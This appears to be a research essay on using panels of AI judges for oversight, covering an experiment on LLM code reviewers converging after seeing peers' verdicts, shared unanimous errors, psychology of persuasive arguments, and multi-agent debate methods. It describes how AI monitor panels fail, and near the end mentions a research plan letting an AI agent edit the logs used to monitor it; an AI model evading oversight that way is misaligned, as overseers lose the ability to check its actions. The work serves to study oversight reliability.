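Shu repeated the first exchange from the same blind verdicts but with different messages. One group of judges reviewed the programs again with no information about their peers. Another group saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning. A third saw randomly generated verdicts with stock phrases as reasons. The comparison covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

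| What the judges saw | Unanimous panels | Share of the full exchange's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| A request to look again | 83.6% | 80% |
| Real verdicts | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

The second look alone reproduced 80 percent of the increase, so most of the disagreement would have disappeared even if the judges had not heard from one another. Real verdicts brought the figure to 91.5 percent. Adding the excerpts of reasoning made another 4.3 percent of the programs unanimous, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 8.1 points.

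This ladder of conditions does not cleanly separate how much each step contributes to the effect. The judges changed about 11 percent of their verdicts in every condition, so seeing peers mainly affected which way they changed, rather than how often. When the verdicts shown were random, 90 percent of changes followed the majority, even though it had no connection to the code. That figure somewhat overstates the majority's influence. Shu set 82 percent of the random verdicts to "correct" to match the rate among the real ones, so a judge that was going to change to "correct" anyway would usually appear to follow the majority.

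The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo changed fewer than 1 percent of its verdicts after the real exchange, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26 percent. Ranked by how often they changed, the judges were in almost the same order when their peers' verdicts were random, which suggests that how often a judge changed its verdicts had little to do with the quality of what it read.

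Other panels may keep more disagreement after a second look, as most of the initially divided groups in *Who Convinced Whom?* did. Shu's judges answered a yes-or-no question about short programs that were mostly correct, and a judge with a mistaken objection may have noticed the mistake the second time.

### What disagreement is good for

Losing the disagreement can be a problem even if a second look mostly removes mistaken objections. The people who run a panel can seldom check every verdict, and they can use the votes to decide which ones to check with a test, a human expert or another judge.

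In Shu's blind votes, 98 of the original 600 programs produced a four-to-three vote. The majority was wrong on 35 percent of these, compared with 15 percent of the rest. An operator who could check only 98 programs would find about 34 wrong verdicts by choosing those with narrow votes, compared with about 17 by choosing at random.

The presence of a dissenter was a much weaker warning of error than the size of the margin. Among the 291 programs that lasted through every round, the blind majority was wrong on 9 percent of the divided votes and 7 percent of the unanimous ones. Shu points out that two-thirds of the errors came on divided votes, but 60 percent of all votes were divided, so two-thirds is only slightly more than chance would produce.

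Narrow decisions are also the only ones that a single new vote can change. Suppose the code is faulty but the panel approves it by four to three. The organizer runs a test, which the code fails, and replaces one judge's vote with the result.

| Original vote | Vote replaced | New vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 3 incorrect | An approval | 3 correct, 4 incorrect | Changes to "incorrect" |
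| 4 correct, 3 incorrect | An objection | 4 correct, 3 incorrect | Stays "correct" |
| 7 correct, 0 incorrect | An approval | 6 correct, 1 incorrect | Stays "correct" |

Replacing one judge would not change a five-to-two verdict either. Shu replaced each judge in turn with a partial test that ran only a fifth of the checks for each program, for a total of 2,037 replacements per round across the 291 programs. In the blind round, eight replacements changed the panel's verdict, all for the better. All eight came from two programs, because replacing any of the four judges in a four-to-three majority could change the verdict. After the first exchange, no replacement changed a verdict.

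An organizer could avoid this limit by letting the test overrule the panel. A failed check proves that a program is faulty even if all seven judges approved it, but passing a fifth of the checks does not prove that a program works. When Shu let the partial test overrule any panel after the exchanges, two of the test's three changes were wrong. When the test could overrule only narrow votes in the blind round, both of its changes were right. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate how letting an imperfect test overrule only narrow votes can limit the errors it introduces.

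Even a well-preserved record of disagreement misses errors that were unanimous from the start, like the eight in Shu's blind round. *JuryProbe* tested for such shared errors by giving three small AI judges false claims, made by changing a number or a name in a true one. For changed numbers, all three judges accepted the same false claim about three times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and for changed names, about 18 times as often.

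*JuryProbe* therefore proposes first testing a panel on claims with known answers. If its members tend to miss the same errors, an organizer should check every claim the panel accepts against a trusted source, even when the vote is unanimous. When the same three judges received a reliable reference for each claim, they no longer accepted any false claim unanimously.

### The programs that dropped out

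More than half of Shu's 600 programs are missing from the main results. After the first exchange, 323 remained, and after the third, 291. Programs on which the judges had disagreed most were more likely to drop out. Of the 277 that dropped out in the first exchange, 31 percent had produced a four-to-three vote, compared with 4 percent of those that stayed. The results therefore can't show how an exchange would have affected 86 of the 98 programs with the narrowest votes.

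Shu deals with part of this problem by following the same 291 programs through every round. Comparing all 600 blind votes with later votes on the programs that remained would have exaggerated the increase in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. But this method cannot show what would have happened to the missing programs, which were harder. The blind majority had been right on only 71 percent of those lost in the first exchange, compared with 92 percent of those that stayed. An exchange might have corrected more errors on the missing programs, or made more of those errors unanimous.

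One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 early losses. Without it, unanimity on the six-judge panel still rose from 55 to 95 percent in one round. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one erratic model, but that panel covered only 298 of the programs through all the rounds.

The experiment's design also limited how much arguments could help. Four hundred characters is about 70 words, enough to report a crash on an empty order but perhaps not to explain a subtle error. The judges had to put their verdict on the first line, before any written reasoning. Written reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests, so the judges might have kept more of their objections if they had written their analysis first.

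The evidence for how quickly panels become unanimous is stronger than the evidence for the effect of the arguments. In two more runs of the first exchange, 94 to 95 percent of panels became unanimous. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 74 to 97 percent in one round, and unanimous errors increased from one to seven.

### How reasons can move a reader but barely change a panel

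Shu's result seems to contradict *Who Convinced Whom?*, where reasoning accounted for 69 percent of a message's influence on Qwen and 60 percent on Gemma. In Shu's experiment, reasoning added only 4.3 percentage points to an increase of about 51. The two studies measured different things, and most of the apparent conflict comes from three differences between them.

The two studies used different baselines. *Who Convinced Whom?* measured influence relative to a model that received nothing from its peers, so its percentages leave out the effect of a second look. Shu's 51 points include that effect. Relative to a second look alone, real verdicts in Shu's study added 6.0 points of unanimity and the reasoning excerpts added another 4.3. By that measure, reasoning accounts for about 42 percent of what the peers contributed, much closer to the figures in *Who Convinced Whom?*

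Shu also measured what reasoning added for judges who could already see the votes, while *Who Convinced Whom?* tested answers and reasoning separately. If either the vote or the argument alone would have persuaded a judge, the switch counts as an effect of the vote under Shu's method, because the judge would have switched without the argument. No group in Shu's experiment read reasoning without verdicts, so the study cannot show how much unanimity arguments alone would have produced.

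A small shift can be enough to change a verdict. For example, if three judges all disagreed with their peers and responded exactly as Qwen did on average, each would move 0.59 logits in response to the peers' answers and 1.31 in response to their reasoning.

| How strongly the judge favors its own verdict | After seeing votes | After seeing votes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 logits | Switches | Switches |
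| 0.5 logits | Switches | Switches |
| 2.5 logits | Keeps its verdict | Keeps its verdict |

Reasoning influences each of these judges more than twice as much as votes do, but it flips no additional verdicts. It would flip the verdict of a judge who started at 1.5 logits, whom votes alone could not persuade. The number of extra flips depends on how many judges start in that middle range, and there may have been few on Shu's relatively easy programs.

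The messages also differed. Shu's judges saw six peers and short excerpts, while the models in *Who Convinced Whom?* saw two peers and their full responses. A vote count is more persuasive when it includes more peers, and shortening an argument can remove the part that would have persuaded someone. Withholding the reasoning is therefore unlikely to preserve much disagreement on a panel like Shu's, where a vote count or even a request to look again removed most of it.

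## When a reader can tell a sound argument from a plausible wrong one

In the urn model, sharing arguments helps a panel only if arguments for correct verdicts persuade more readers than arguments for wrong ones. That depends largely on whether readers can check the arguments. A reviewer who reads that the code "fails on an empty list" can run it on an empty list and see whether it does. Someone who reads "this research plan seems unsafe" has no similar way to test the claim, and may judge it by how sensible it sounds.

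### Demonstrability

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis named this property demonstrability in 1986. A problem is demonstrable if someone with the right answer can prove it to the others using knowledge they share, as in arithmetic or logic. They listed four conditions for demonstrability, which the claim about the code meets and the claim about the plan mostly doesn't.

| Condition | "It fails on an empty list" | "This research plan seems unsafe" |
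|---|---|---|
| The members agree on how to settle the question | Running the code settles it | They may disagree about what counts as unsafe |
| They have enough information | The code is in front of them | The answer depends on what happens later |
| Those who are wrong can recognize the right answer when they see it | They see the crash | A sound warning and a false alarm may read alike |
| Those who are right have the ability, motivation and time to prove it | One sentence is enough | It may take an experiment |

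On problems with a demonstrable answer, groups tend to follow a pattern researchers call "truth wins," in which one member who understands the answer convinces the rest, even if they all start out against it. When nobody can prove an answer correct, as on questions of taste, the majority usually prevails. Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the readers as well as the problem, since a proof in algebraic geometry is demonstrable to a panel of geometers but not to most other people.

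### How well readers must discriminate

An argument that nobody can check is still some evidence if sound arguments tend to be more convincing. Suppose a judge finds 80 percent of justified warnings convincing, but also 60 percent of unjustified ones. A convincing warning then multiplies the odds that something is wrong by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. A bare vote that something is wrong, from a judge who is right 70 percent of the time, would multiply them by about 2.3.

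For a whole panel, let h be the chance that a judge who starts out wrong switches to the right verdict, and b the chance that a judge who starts out right switches to a wrong one. If a share a of the judges start out right, the exchange changes their average accuracy by

(1 − a)h − ab.

The result is positive only if h/b is greater than a/(1 − a). If 30 percent of the judges start out right, h/b only has to exceed 0.43, so the panel can improve even if its members are easier to mislead than to correct. If 70 percent start out right, the panel improves only if a wrong judge is more than 2.3 times as likely to switch as a right one.

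In Hao and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4o judges read their peers' reasoning, 40 percent of those who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 32 percent of those who started out right switched to a wrong one. If those rates were the same on all questions, reading arguments would raise individual accuracy only where fewer than 56 percent of the judges started out right. The rates surely vary, but the calculation shows why an exchange that helps on hard questions may do harm on easier ones.

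### Arguments without confidence

People who know the right answer may persuade others because they sound confident. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy math problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave 42 students in Paris three trick problems. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. After answering each problem, the students read a printed justification by an earlier participant, without phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess" that would show how confident the writer was.

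Two larger online experiments used a puzzle about marriage. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say that nobody can tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

| Problems | Wrong at first, switched after a correct argument | Right at first, switched after a wrong argument |
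|---|---|---|
| Three trick problems | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments chosen by the researchers | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments drawn at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

In the first marriage experiment, 62 of the 65 people who switched could then explain the right answer correctly, so they had understood the argument. People who had been more confident in their wrong answer were about as likely to switch as the others.

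Another test changed the question so that the argument for "yes" no longer worked. Participants now had to say whether a married person was looking at another married person, which really is impossible to tell. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched after reading the old argument alongside one for the right answer. So the wording that had persuaded others had little effect when the argument was wrong.

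The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look. People who solve a trick problem have often already considered and rejected the obvious wrong answer, so they learn nothing new from an argument for it. These experiments did not test whether people could resist a wrong argument they had never thought of, which an AI judge could easily produce.

Trouche and colleagues also had 98 Swiss students solve the marriage puzzle alone and then in small groups. The share of right answers rose from 22 to 63 percent. All 11 of the analyzed groups that had at least one member with the right answer adopted it. In five of those groups, a single student persuaded peers who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong.

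They left out one more group, which had rejected its correct member's answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case, since a widower might be neither. They understood the logic but disagreed about what the words meant, so the group failed the first condition for demonstrability. Overseers who apply a word such as "unsafe" without a shared definition may have the same problem.

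### A vote of 45 to 5

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, compared arguments with vote counts directly. They gave 156 people the marriage puzzle, then told them how 50 earlier participants had supposedly voted. Some were told that 45 had said "yes" and 5 had said that nobody could tell, and others were told the reverse. Half of the 156 also read one argument for each answer.

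| What people who started out wrong saw | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 gave the right answer | 0% |
| 45 of 50 gave the wrong answer | 0% |
| 45 of 50 gave the right answer, plus an argument for each side | 62% |
| 45 of 50 gave the wrong answer, plus an argument for each side | 47% |

None of the 59 people who started out wrong and saw only a count changed their answer. The 15-point difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so this small experiment can't show whether the count added anything to the arguments.

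This indifference to a large majority contrasts sharply with Asch's experiments and with the grant reviewers who changed nearly half of their scores. The participants answered online, without facing anyone, and were probably very sure of their answers. Ignoring the majority is also reasonable on a puzzle that most people get wrong, although the participants couldn't have known that this was such a puzzle. They would probably have given a vote count more weight on a question they felt unsure about.

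In a companion experiment, the researchers told 160 people the right answer. Of those who had been wrong, 39 percent accepted it when given no argument, and 78 percent accepted it when given one. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted it without an argument could give a complete reason for their new answer, compared with 25 of the 40 who had read the argument. An overseer who switches to match a respected colleague may likewise be unable to defend the new verdict.

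In another experiment, complete arguments persuaded 50 percent of the people who had been wrong, while incomplete ones, such as a bare remark that Linda's marital status made no difference, persuaded 22 percent. Still, 18 of the 26 people who accepted an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one, filling in the missing steps themselves. This suggests that a brief hint can work if the reader can finish the reasoning.

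Such rates strongly affect a panel's verdict. Suppose five of the seven code reviewers approve the faulty code and both dissenters keep their votes. The verdict is reversed if at least two of the five switch. If each has a 45 percent chance of accepting the argument about empty orders, as in the first Paris experiment, this happens about 74 percent of the time. If each has a 15 percent chance, the rate Hao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o when three of its four peers shared its wrong answer, it happens about 16 percent of the time.

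### Larger crowds and harder facts

Claidière and colleagues also tested 12 classes of university students, averaging 19 students each. After five minutes of solitary work, students in half the classes discussed the problems with their neighbors, while students in the other half could look at their neighbors' answers but not talk. The right answers spread quickly in the classes that talked. In the silent classes, seeing the answers did not speed up improvement. In one class that talked, nobody had the right answer to one of the problems when the discussion began, and the class never found it.

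In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) repeated the test with 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns. The visitors sat in groups of 20 to 208, worked alone for five minutes, and then talked to the people around them.

| Problem | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage puzzle, share right | 12% | 84% |
| Bat and ball, share right | 41% | 91% |
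| Groups whose majority was right on either problem | 2 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Elevators in the Empire State Building, average individual error | 55 | 48 |
| Goals in the 2010 World Cup, average individual error | 96 | 52 |

The two logical problems show how discussion can overturn a wrong majority that plain voting would have left in place. No comparison group continued in silence, but a few more minutes of thinking alone are unlikely to explain such large gains.

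Results for estimates of fact were more mixed. Most people had guessed too few elevators, and discussion moved all six groups' averages closer to the true figure of 73. On the World Cup question, individuals' guesses improved greatly, but the average got better in two groups and worse in two. As in the Zurich experiment, the high and low guesses had mostly just moved closer together.

People can partly demonstrate facts of this kind. Someone who remembers that the tournament has 64 matches can argue that, at two or three goals per match, the total must be between 128 and 192 goals. Others can check the multiplication, and the true total, 145, is in that range. But none of them can prove the exact number, and someone who misremembers the number of matches can make an equally neat argument for a wrong range.

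### Where arguments failed

Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had found the right answer settled on it. On the third, about a stamp collector's series of transactions, only 8 of 13 such groups did. In four of those 13 groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than those with another answer, and only one of the four settled on the right answer. The children who solved the problem had sound reasons, but they may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

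Levin and Druyan found in 1993 that discussion made children less accurate on a physics question that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, the rate at which something turns. Trouche and colleagues point out that 13-year-olds had probably never learned the distinction, so the more sensible arguments may have favored the wrong answer. Overseers of AI work could be in the same position if the work depends on ideas they have not yet learned.

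Arguments also fail where experts disagree about the answer. Stanovich and West found that arguments for the textbook answer to some probability problems were no more convincing than arguments against it. Scholars had disputed those answers for years, so ordinary readers were unlikely to settle the dispute in a few minutes.

Even on a demonstrable problem, people have to engage with one another's reasons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is. Panel members who all agree at the start have little reason to argue.

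### Human raters and the help they receive

Two studies of paid online data labelers come closer to oversight. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers to label sentences and justify their labels, then reconsider after reading a justification from someone who disagreed. The workers became more accurate. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) instead let workers who disagreed argue back and forth in real time.

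When workers identified relationships stated in a sentence, live argument improved individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the earlier method. On a word game with many possible answers, live argument raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. Workers can defend a label by pointing to particular words, and in a live exchange they can ask about the step they doubt, whereas a justification written in advance may address objections the reader never had.

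Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who fact-checked AI-written statements with help from an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and evidence it had found, they were better at trusting it when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong.

Raters who get an explanation with a verdict can accept the conclusion without checking the evidence. Raters who see only the evidence have to draw their own conclusion, and may notice when a source doesn't support the statement. This still depends on the assistant finding the right sources, because raters can't weigh a document it left out.

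### Models on problems with a proof

Language models can solve and check many logical problems, so truth might be expected to win among them too. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The solver has to work out who is who from a statement by each character. Anyone can check a proposed solution against the statements one by one.

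Three models first solved each puzzle alone, then debated one character at a time. The share of puzzles that the panel solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters, from 6 to 47 percent with six, and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. These gains can't all be credited to the debate, because going through the characters one at a time also let the models reconsider their answers and use a more careful method, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, could break ties in the final vote.

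When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was part of a majority that was wrong about a character in the debates, it ended up right 34 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did so 30 percent of the time, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, only 3.6 percent. A proof existed every time, but Flash-Lite rarely found or recognized it, so for that model the puzzles did not meet the third condition for demonstrability.

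Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the quality of the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments were right in the end more than 90 percent of the time. Teammates corrected their answers less often after good arguments from the stronger GPT-5 mini than after good arguments from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, 80 against 93 percent on the largest puzzles. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't judge the quality of what they read. But the gap may also come from differences between the teams, since a strong model in a mixed team tends to have weaker teammates, which would make more mistakes whatever it told them.

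### Answering one peer at a time

In most debates, every model receives the same collection of responses and is asked to revise its own. *Beyond Answer Sharing* tests a method called TrueMAD, in which each model also writes a separate message to every other model before each revision, commenting on the recipient's reasoning. The sender can support a step in that reasoning, challenge it or ask a question, and the recipient is free to ignore the message.

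The main experiment used four copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds of answers. The questions came from AIME (a high-school mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). Two controls made the same number of extra calls to the model. In one, the copies received general notes on the group's responses. In the other, they received critiques they had written of their own work.

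| Average accuracy of individual copies | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Debate with self-critiques | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

TrueMAD raised majority accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points over ordinary debate, and individual accuracy by an average of 3.6. General notes raised individual accuracy by only about 1 point on average, and self-critiques by less than half a point, so extra computation explains only part of the gain. Telling models to examine their peers' reasoning critically, without the separate messages, also helped much less.

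The messages seem to have made the copies more selective about when to switch. On the AIME questions, wrong copies in ordinary debate were 0.85 times as likely to correct themselves as right copies were to go wrong, compared with 1.96 times as likely with TrueMAD. That is a large improvement in h/b, but 1.96 would still fall short of the 2.3 that a panel needs when 70 percent of its members start out right.

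Writing to every peer adds many messages to a debate. Four copies send 12 extra messages before each revision, or 48 over the whole debate, in addition to the 20 responses an ordinary debate requires. Seven judges would send 42 before each revision. The experiment compared TrueMAD with other debates and a single model, but not with a plain vote among the first answers, which has often been hard for debates to beat.

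### Training models on one another's responses

Another approach is to train models to make better use of a debate. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model, without an answer key, to prefer responses that ended up in the majority over those in the minority.

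Training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the contrast between majority and minority reasoning raised the accuracy of the majority answer after a debate from 33 to 60 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Training it only to imitate the majority's responses raised accuracy to just 34 percent, so the contrast was important. But the model trained on the contrast also improved from 23 to 46 percent when it worked alone, so much of the gain in debate may have come from better first answers rather than a better ability to recognize sound arguments.

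The method is risky for oversight because it treats the majority's reasoning as better. This works when majorities are usually right, as they may be on many mathematical problems. But on the questions that Girard and colleagues call tricky, where most judges are confidently wrong, the same training would teach a model to prefer the error. The training also makes a model's answers more consistent across attempts, so copies prone to the same mistake might disagree about it less often.

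### Which oversight tasks are checkable

Overseers make claims of both kinds, sometimes about the same piece of work.

| A judge's claim | What another judge can do |
|---|---|
| The code fails on an empty list | Run it |
| Line 12 of the proof divides by zero | Work through the line or use a proof checker |
| The model reported 40 tests, but the log shows 32 | Count the tests in the log |
| The cited article contradicts the summary | Read the article |
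| The chatbot's reply is too blunt | Compare it with a written standard, if there is one |
| This research plan seems unsafe | Form an opinion |

Research on AI safety contains many judgments like the last one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two scored near chance and one below it. The same generation of models can produce and check difficult mathematical proofs, so greater skill at demonstrable problems hasn't brought better judgment of research proposals.

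With only 92 pairs, even a score of 60 percent could be little better than guessing. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time should get about half the voting weight of one who is right 70 percent of the time. *TASTE* tested separate judgments, so it doesn't show whether the models would have done better after reading one another's arguments. But a model that can't tell which proposal is better will probably struggle to tell which argument about them is better, since both require the same knowledge.

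Judges can sometimes turn part of a vague claim into one that others can check. For example, a reviewer who thinks a research plan is unsafe might write that the plan lets an AI agent edit the logs people use to monitor the agent. The rest of the panel can then check the agent's permissions in the plan, though they may still disagree about how dangerous those permissions are.

It's usually easier to prove that something is wrong than that nothing is. If the two dissenters are right, one of them can show the other five a crash. If the five are right, they can refute a specific objection by running the code, but they can't easily refute the reviewer who says the code looks too short.
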